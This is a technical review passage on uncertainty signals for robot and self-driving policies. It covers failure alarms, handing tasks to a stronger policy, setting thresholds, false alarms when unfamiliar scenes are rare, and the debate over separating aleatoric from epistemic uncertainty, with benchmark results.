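The entropy signal alone was more accurate (74%) than the novelty signal alone (67%), even though it measures only the spread of one policy's actions and doesn't account for uncertainty about the policy's parameters. This is further evidence that a single network's output can help predict failure. The trial compared alarms with how the runs ended, so it doesn't show that responding to an alarm would have prevented a failure.

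### Handing a task to a stronger policy

Keller and colleagues also measured what happens when a more capable policy, standing in for human help, takes over the most uncertain tasks. This policy had learned from demonstrations of all the tasks and succeeded in about 80% of attempts, while the weaker policies succeeded in 24% at first and in about half after further training. The researchers ranked 500 starting situations by uncertainty and calculated the combined success rate as the stronger policy took over more of them. They then scored the ranking, with 0 meaning it was no better than random and 1 meaning it matched the best order in hindsight.

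The two versions of feature distance, which use one trained policy, scored 0.50 and 0.51. The best measure of disagreement between two policies scored 0.48, but another scored 0.20, so using two policies did not guarantee a better decision. The entropy signal used in FIPER scored only 0.29 here, perhaps because Keller and colleagues measured it once, before the robot moved, rather than throughout the run.

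Counting the demonstrations of each task would have scored 0.52, so scores on this test too mainly reflect how well a method recognises which tasks the demonstrations cover. Within a task, the best score was only 0.11, partly because of luck. After ten rounds of further training, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated attempts at the same situation.

The researchers therefore ran a second test with larger differences within each task, such as a reworded instruction or a blacked-out wrist camera. The better version of feature distance now scored 0.46 within tasks, and disagreement scored 0.40. The stronger policy had trained on these changes, so it could handle them. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the weaker policy succeeded in none. But when something hid most of the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage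 points worse than the weaker one, so even an accurate warning would be of little use there.

In another experiment, the scores determined which demonstrations to request, as in the earlier driving trials. After 75 requests, policies succeeded in 55% of attempts when the requests were random, 62% or 66% when feature distance guided them, depending on the version, and 62% or 64% when disagreement did. The faster version of feature distance added about one minute of processor time per round, compared with about 44 minutes for disagreement, mostly because disagreement required continued training of a second policy. Feature distance also never selected a demonstration that had already been collected, so its results don't show that it was better at selecting among new ones.

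All of this took place in simulation and before the robot started moving. Keller and colleagues did not test a handover halfway through a task or help from a real person.

### Matching the response to the cause

The most direct test of separate responses is a simulated trial in *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). A robot arm had to lift a cube while the researchers added noise to its sensors, doubled the cube's mass, or did both. One alarm measured how far the current observation was from normal ones and triggered a cleaner reading. The other compared the robot's last movement with the average prediction of five small networks and triggered a 30% reduction in the strength of the arm's actions. The table gives success rates in percent over 1,000 attempts.

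| Response | Normal | Sensor noise | Heavier cube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Cleaner reading at every step | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Weaker action at every step | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both responses to either alarm | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| The matching response to each alarm | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Matching the response to the alarm worked best whenever there was a disturbance. With the heavier cube, applying both responses whenever either alarm went off was slightly worse than doing nothing.

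The cleaner reading is unrealistic, however, because the simulator produced it by averaging five noisy readings generated from the true state of the arm and cube, which a real robot cannot access. Averaging at every step also reduced success with the heavier cube from 72.4% to 64.8%, although it should do no harm when the readings are already accurate. Kumar and colleagues attribute this drop to "resampling artifacts". Part of the advantage of separate alarms therefore comes from avoiding a side effect that another way of cleaning the readings might not have.

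A more basic problem is that the alarms don't measure what their names suggest. Kumar and colleagues call the first alarm aleatoric because it is meant to detect sensor noise, but it measures distance from normal observations, which is closer to a novelty score. They call the second epistemic, but it measures prediction error after the event and ignores disagreement among the five networks, so one network could produce the same kind of signal. The trial shows that it helps to tell a sensor fault from a change in physics, but not that splitting the uncertainty in a model's prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts leads to better actions.

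Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, estimated both kinds of uncertainty but responded to them in the same way during training. Their simulated car learned by trial and error to cross junctions without traffic lights. One network had several output heads, each predicting a range of possible future rewards. Disagreement between the heads measured epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of the worse outcomes for the chosen action measured aleatoric uncertainty. If either was high, CARLA's rule-based driver took over.

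In fairly dense traffic this raised success from 67% to 74%, and in the densest traffic from 55% to 61%. Letting the expert take over for only one step at a time brought no clear gain, and the best results came from five steps of help followed by at least five without. When advice was available for 75% of training, success fell below that of the learner without an expert.

After training, the car stopped whenever the aleatoric signal was unusually high. Its success rate in fairly dense traffic was 76% with this rule and 74% without it. When a different epistemic measure was used, the rate was 71% with the rule, compared with 73% for the best version without it. Stopping is a sensible response to a junction with a blocked view, but results varied by about 5 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show that it helped.

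None of these trials shows that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as the terms are used for learned expert models, improves the action taken. The number of networks needed also varies between trials.

| Trial | Signal | Networks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menda and colleagues | Dropout outputs compared with the expert's action | One | The expert acts |
| Kelly and colleagues | Variance of an ensemble's commands | Several | Nothing automatic; the human decides |
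| Cui and colleagues | Spread and change of dropout outputs | One | A human takes control |
| Adaptive RIP | Variance of an ensemble's plan scores | Several | The expert gives a demonstration |
| Römer and colleagues | Novelty of features and entropy of actions | One policy and a small added network | An alarm |
| Keller and colleagues | Distance between features | One | A stronger policy takes over, or the system requests a demonstration |
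| Kumar and colleagues | Distance from normal observations, and error in predicted movement | One policy and five small added networks | A cleaner reading or a weaker action |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Disagreement between heads, and spread of predicted rewards | One, with several heads | The expert acts in training; the car stops afterwards |

### Setting the threshold

A common way to set a threshold is to record the score during normal operation and choose a value that it rarely exceeds. The recordings must come from the machine running as it will in use. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for prediction error from separately sampled movements, the alarm went off on more than 98% of normal steps, because errors were five to ten times larger when the arm ran continuously. They then recorded a normal run of 300 steps and multiplied the 95th percentile of its scores by 1.5, which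 reduced alarms to less than 1% of normal steps.

During training, Abouelazm and colleagues used a threshold set at a fixed percentile of recent scores. It adapts as the learner improves, but some scores will exceed it even if nothing unfamiliar happens. This is a reasonable way to ration expert help, but it would be risky as a safety alarm, because after a long stretch of unfamiliar road, high scores would start to count as normal.

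Römer and colleagues used conformal prediction, which can guarantee a limit on false alarms without assuming a particular distribution of scores. In a simple version, an engineer records the highest score in each of $M$ successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the $M+1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $1/(M+1)$. With ten runs, the number available for each real task, this limit is 1 in 11. Guaranteeing a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 successful runs.

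Such a guarantee does not apply to successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, and it does not set a minimum for how many failures the alarm will catch. The two types of FIPER threshold that carry the guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs in the mixed tests, but caught only 59% and 72% of failures. The 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate came from a third type, which has no such guarantee.

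### When unfamiliar scenes are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a million scenes there are 1,000 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 900. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

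$$\frac{900}{900 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.8\%.$$

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. At the current 5% rate, catching all the unfamiliar scenes instead of 90% would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 2%.

Failures are usually much more common in trials than in normal operation, which hides this problem. Cui and colleagues tested their warning on routes where the network was known to drive badly, and Römer and colleagues deliberately caused failures. FIPER's rates of 91% and 35% mean that 72% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs fail, but fewer than 3% are correct if 1 run in 100 fails.

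Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the response does. In the example with a million scenes, there are about 55 false alarms for every correct one. Responding to them all is worthwhile only if responding to a correct alarm prevents more than 55 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes. Easing off the accelerator for a moment might meet this condition, but stopping in a motorway lane probably would not, because stopping there is dangerous.

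If a warning calls a person, the timing of the alarms matters as well as their number. Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 cars asks for help once an hour, and each request takes one minute. On average, about 17 operators are busy. If a storm or a road closure affects the whole city and each car now asks every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 operators. An operations centre staffed for the average day would fall behind just when the cars most needed help, and stopped cars waiting for an answer could block the road.

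## Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be kept apart

A trigger that calls the expert at the roundabout but not at the junction works only if engineers can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Some researchers object that the definitions conflict, and others object that the usual estimates of the two rise and fall together.

### What the model can see

In their plain-language account, Filos and colleagues use the choice between left and right at a junction as their example of aleatoric uncertainty, which they describe as "caused by lack of information". They also note that a destination settles the choice. But "epistemic" is the usual term for uncertainty due to missing information, and most definitions treat aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible.

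The same problem arises with dice. A roll is a standard example of pure chance, but Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that someone who knew the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the result. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct only relative to a model and its data. If $z$ is an input that the model lacks, the variance it faces in scene $x$ is

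$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, z] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]\big)^2\Big].$$

The second term is the variance that the missing input would explain. Suppose half the drivers at the junction are going somewhere on the left and half somewhere on the right, and 95% of each group take the matching turn. If a left turn counts as 1 and a right turn as 0, the variance is 0.25 for a model that lacks the destination and 0.0475 for one that has it. Adding the destination would therefore remove 81% of the supposedly irreducible variance.

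*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce. On this view, uncertainty about the turn is epistemic for a car that can ask its passenger for the destination and aleatoric for one that cannot. The paper criticises an earlier method for language models that classed a question's ambiguity as aleatoric and then proposed asking the user to clarify it, which is much the same mistake as in the junction example.

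The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the inputs and the family of models, but it is well defined once those are fixed. The density in a deep imitative model does not take the goal as an input, so the spread between turning left and turning right is aleatoric for that density. The planner adds the goal afterwards. This dependence causes no trouble while a car is driving, because its inputs are fixed.

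When engineers redesign a model, adding an input can replace aleatoric uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty. With ten thousand recordings of a junction where half the drivers turn left, the plausible range for that share extends about one percentage point either way. If engineers add the driver's destination as an input, the recordings cover 100 destinations equally, and the model learns each one separately, then each destination has only 100 recordings. For a destination where 95% of drivers turn left, the range around that share extends about four points either way.

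### More quantities than words

A second complaint is that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each have too many meanings. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* lists four quantities that researchers have called aleatoric: the randomness of the process that produced the training data, the randomness of the test data, the entropy of a model's prediction after unlimited data, and the average entropy of the predictions under the currently plausible parameter settings. These can all differ, for example when a model learns from CARLA's autopilot and engineers test it on human drivers. "Epistemic" has at least three meanings: the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information, and the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring.

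The paper proposes starting from a decision instead. Let $\ell(a, y)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The uncertainty in a prediction $p$ is the expected loss of the best action available to someone who believes $p$:

$$h[p] = \min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\ell(a, y)\big].$$

Whether $h$ is the variance or the entropy depends on what the prediction is for. If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, $h$ is the entropy.

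Other losses can give quite different answers. Suppose a car that waits has a loss of 1, and a car that goes has a loss of 100 if an oncoming driver turns across its path and 0 otherwise. If the chance of that turn is 50%, going has an expected loss of 50, so the car should wait and $h$ is 1. If the chance is 5%, going still has an expected loss of 5, so $h$ is again 1, although the entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20 nats. Going becomes the better action, and $h$ starts to fall, only when the chance drops below 1%.

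The reducible part is the expected fall in $h$ after training on $m$ more observations:

$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

Its value depends on the loss, the training method and the method of collecting new data. Unlike the mutual information, it doesn't require a posterior, so it also applies to a model with one parameter setting.

This does not help a point estimate represent its own uncertainty. In the earlier regression, its predicted variance did not change with the number of training points, so its reducible uncertainty is zero, even though more data greatly reduced its true error. The paper warns against confusing a model's predicted uncertainty with its performance and recommends checking predictions against outside data.

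Mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. In some experiments on choosing training data, total entropy would have been a better estimate, but choosing data by mutual information led to better predictions. The researchers suggest that mutual information estimates the value of the next observation more accurately than the value of unlimited data, although they don't claim this always holds.

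An inaccurate estimate can also still serve as an alarm, which only needs higher scores in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones.

### A fact that familiar data cannot reveal

Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data". Young proves that this definition conflicts with the standard measure, mutual information. The proof uses a simpler version of the hidden coin toss from the earlier test of ensembles.

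An unseen coin toss has set a hidden bit $J$ to 0 or 1, and there are two kinds of place. In the first, each outcome is a fresh coin toss, independent of $J$. In the second, every outcome equals $J$. The model trains only on data from the first kind and has to predict an outcome in the second.

The training data look the same whatever $J$ is, so the posterior probability of each value stays at one half however much data arrives. The entropy of the prediction is therefore $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew $J$ could predict the outcome with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is

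$$I(y; J \mid \mathcal{D}) = \log 2 - 0 = \log 2$$

for any amount of training data. A single observation in the second kind of place reveals $J$ and reduces this to zero. Mutual information thus counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. By the other definition none of it is epistemic, because more training data never removes it, but it cannot be aleatoric either.

Driving data from a town without roundabouts is similar, however much of it there is. Let $J$ be whether cars already on a roundabout or cars joining it have priority, and suppose that nothing in the town depends on this rule. A million more hours of driving at the town's junctions would not reveal $J$, but one recording at a roundabout could. Real roundabouts are a less extreme case, because driving at junctions also teaches a model to stay on the road and avoid other cars, which is useful at roundabouts too.

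Young also calculates how quickly the right kind of data reduces epistemic uncertainty. If experts follow the rule only 90% of the time, this uncertainty starts at 0.368 nats, as in the ensemble test. Ten recordings at roundabouts reduce it to at most 0.006 nats on average, while recordings from the town still remove none of it.

The result is similar if roundabouts are very rare rather than absent, say 1 in 100,000 scenes. By Young's bounds, at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats would remain on average after 60,701 independent scenes, the size of the original deep imitative model's training set. About 1.2 million scenes would be enough to bring the average remainder below 0.01 nats.

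Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how one collects the data. This gives three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different kind of data would remove. Young acknowledges that the idea is not new, but the proof is new. If epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about which model of the expert is right, then uncertainty about the hidden bit is epistemic, and the contradiction disappears.

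A fleet operator who responds to a high epistemic score by sending more cars around the same town may learn nothing useful. Calibration tests would not reveal the problem, because a model that gives each outcome a probability of 50% in the second kind of place is perfectly calibrated over many repetitions.

New information can even move uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose the next driver is equally likely to turn left or right, and $J$ is an unrelated coin toss. Knowing $J$ would not help to predict the turn, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the turn are aleatoric. We then learn that the turn is left if the coin landed heads and right if it landed tails. The turn is as uncertain as before, but knowing $J$ would now settle it, so all 0.693 nats have become epistemic.

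### Wrong models and mixed experts

Gruber and colleagues use the standard breakdown of a prediction's expected squared error to show where a wrong model fits in:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \hat y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat y)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\text{bias}^2}_{\text{wrong model}}.$$

The estimation term is how much the prediction $\hat y$ would vary between training sets. It shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias does not necessarily shrink. A posterior over parameters does not account for this bias.

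Some errors do not appear even in the bias. Suppose a branch has fallen in the road, and half the drivers pass it one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. If the model can output only a single Gaussian for the car's sideways position, unlimited data will give it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both figures are correct, so the bias and the epistemic term are both zero, even though the predicted density is highest at the branch.

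A deep imitative model avoids this mistake by building the trajectory step by step. More generally, researchers sometimes argue that a flexible enough network makes model error negligible. Gruber and colleagues reply that this is true only if all the relevant inputs are present and accurately measured, and often they are not.

The expert's identity is one input that may be missing. Their closest example is a dataset labelled by people of differing reliability, with no record of who labelled what. In driving, suppose half the recorded drivers wait for a large gap 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. A model trained on the pooled recordings gives waiting a probability of 50%, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, and recordings of more drivers would not change this. But if a driver has just waited, the chance that they wait next time is 82%, and the entropy falls to 0.47 nats.

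Part of this uncertainty is therefore about what kind of driver is at the wheel. Watching the same driver for longer reduces this part, yet the model classifies it all as aleatoric. This discards information that would help a car predict another driver's behaviour. When a car plans its own path, its designers have to choose which driving habit it should copy, because more data cannot settle that choice.

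Pooling can also make the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty too low for some drivers. If 90% of drivers are residents who always turn left and 10% are visitors who split evenly, the pooled variance is 0.0475. The true variance is zero for residents and 0.25 for visitors.

Engineers can use a more flexible family of models, record who was driving, and check predictions against held-out recordings. Such a check would show that the single Gaussian fits poorly at the branch. It wouldn't reveal a mistake in a kind of scene that nobody has recorded, so these steps only partly answer the objection.

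### A benchmark with nineteen methods

Conceptual problems would matter less if the usual estimates worked well in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using photographs from the large ImageNet collection and the much smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, produce a distribution over predictions, so the researchers could split its entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

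The epistemic and aleatoric estimates were nearly interchangeable. Their rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation is expected because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network has less experience with ambiguous images. To estimate how much, the researchers compared the epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found correlations of at most 0.45. This figure may be somewhat too low because human disagreement is a noisy measure with many tied values, but it is well below 0.78.

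The way the split is calculated probably contributes to the correlation. Suppose two ensemble members choose between two classes, and their logits differ by 1. If the logits are 0.5 and −0.5, the average entropy is 0.66 nats and the mutual information is 0.030. If they are 4.5 and 3.5, the average entropy is 0.10 and the mutual information is 0.002. The same difference in logits changes the probabilities much more when the image is ambiguous.

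The researchers also tested each method on tasks meant to isolate one kind of uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, they compared the estimates with the annotators' disagreement, and nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, the methods had to detect mildly corrupted images. The best detector used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Its advantage was that it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and it no longer led when the corruptions were more severe. The feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues, which did well on house numbers, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%.

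Disagreement between predictions was often not the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though theory recommends it. One type of ensemble, whose members share most of their layers, was the second-best detector with its best score, but did no better than an ordinary single network with the epistemic term from the entropy split.

Mucsányi and colleagues studied only image classification, with networks trained on plenty of data, so the correlations may differ for trajectories or small datasets. Results did not transfer well even between their two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The methods' rankings on the two had a correlation below 0.5 for nine of the thirteen tasks.

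### Near-zero correlation in object tracking

A later study seems to contradict the benchmark. Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, calculated two uncertainty scores for pedestrian detections in video. Across 21,324 detections, the correlation between the scores was only 0.048.

The aleatoric score is the Mahalanobis distance of a detection's features from the average. The epistemic score combines three other measurements: how few similar examples are nearby in feature space, how little those neighbours vary, and how much the features change from layer to layer. The two scores therefore have less of their calculation in common than they would if both came from splitting the entropy of a set of predictions.

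Kumar and colleagues also chose the weights of the three measurements to lower the correlation with the aleatoric score. This tuning reduced the average size of the correlation over 24 combinations of detector and dataset from 0.23 with equal weights to 0.047. Tuning explains part of the difference from the benchmark, though 0.23 is already far below 0.78. The paper's text gives a range of 0.011 to 0.082 for the remaining correlation, but one of its tables includes values up to 0.197.

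Low correlation between the two scores does not show that each measures the uncertainty it is named for. A random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric score. Mucsányi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance detected corrupted images well and was unrelated to human disagreement, so they treated it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues use the same kind of distance for aleatoric uncertainty, arguing that blurred or partly hidden pedestrians have unusual features. Their score correlated with detection error (0.48 on one video), but either kind of uncertainty can lead to errors.

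The two scores were still useful together. Kumar and colleagues used them to choose one of five detector sizes for each video frame, picking a larger one when the epistemic score was high. This saved 58% of the computation needed to run the largest detector throughout, compared with 45% when a single combined score guided the choice. Accuracy barely changed. Separate scores can evidently help a system choose a response even if they do not measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named after.

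### What is left for a single network

None of these objections affects the proof about point estimates. Changing the inputs changes what counts as aleatoric, but a model with one parameter setting still has no other settings whose predictions could differ. In the hidden-bit problem, its mutual information would be zero whether it gave each outcome 50% or gave one of them 99%.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give a practical example of what this costs. They adjust a trained ensemble of classifiers with two constants. If $f_k$ is the vector of logits from member $k$ and $\bar f$ is the average over members, the adjusted logits are

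$$f_k' = \frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_k - \bar f)}{c_1}.$$

Raising $c_1$ makes every member less confident, while raising $c_2$ increases the disagreement between members. With two classes, a member's lead for the first class is its first logit minus its second. Suppose two members both have a lead of 2 in a familiar scene, so the ensemble's confidence is 88%. In an unfamiliar scene, their leads are 3 and 1, and the confidence is 84%. Setting $c_2$ to 3 leaves the confidence at 88% in the familiar scene but lowers it to 63% in the unfamiliar one.

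With a single network, $f_k$ equals $\bar f$, so $c_2$ has no effect. If the network gives the same logits for two scenes, $c_1$ cannot lower confidence in only one of them.

On text classification tasks, using both constants reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. With both constants, an ensemble of five could outperform ensembles of up to 50 that had only one. Heiss and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They choose the constants using held-out data from the same tasks, so the chosen $c_2$ is not guaranteed to be right for unfamiliar inputs.

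The benchmark results are less favourable to the broader claim that a single parameter estimate cannot flag unfamiliar scenes. Mucsányi and colleagues paired Mahalanobis distance with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier's output and found a rank correlation of only 0.15, far below that of any entropy split they tested on ImageNet. Both scores can be computed from a single parameter estimate.
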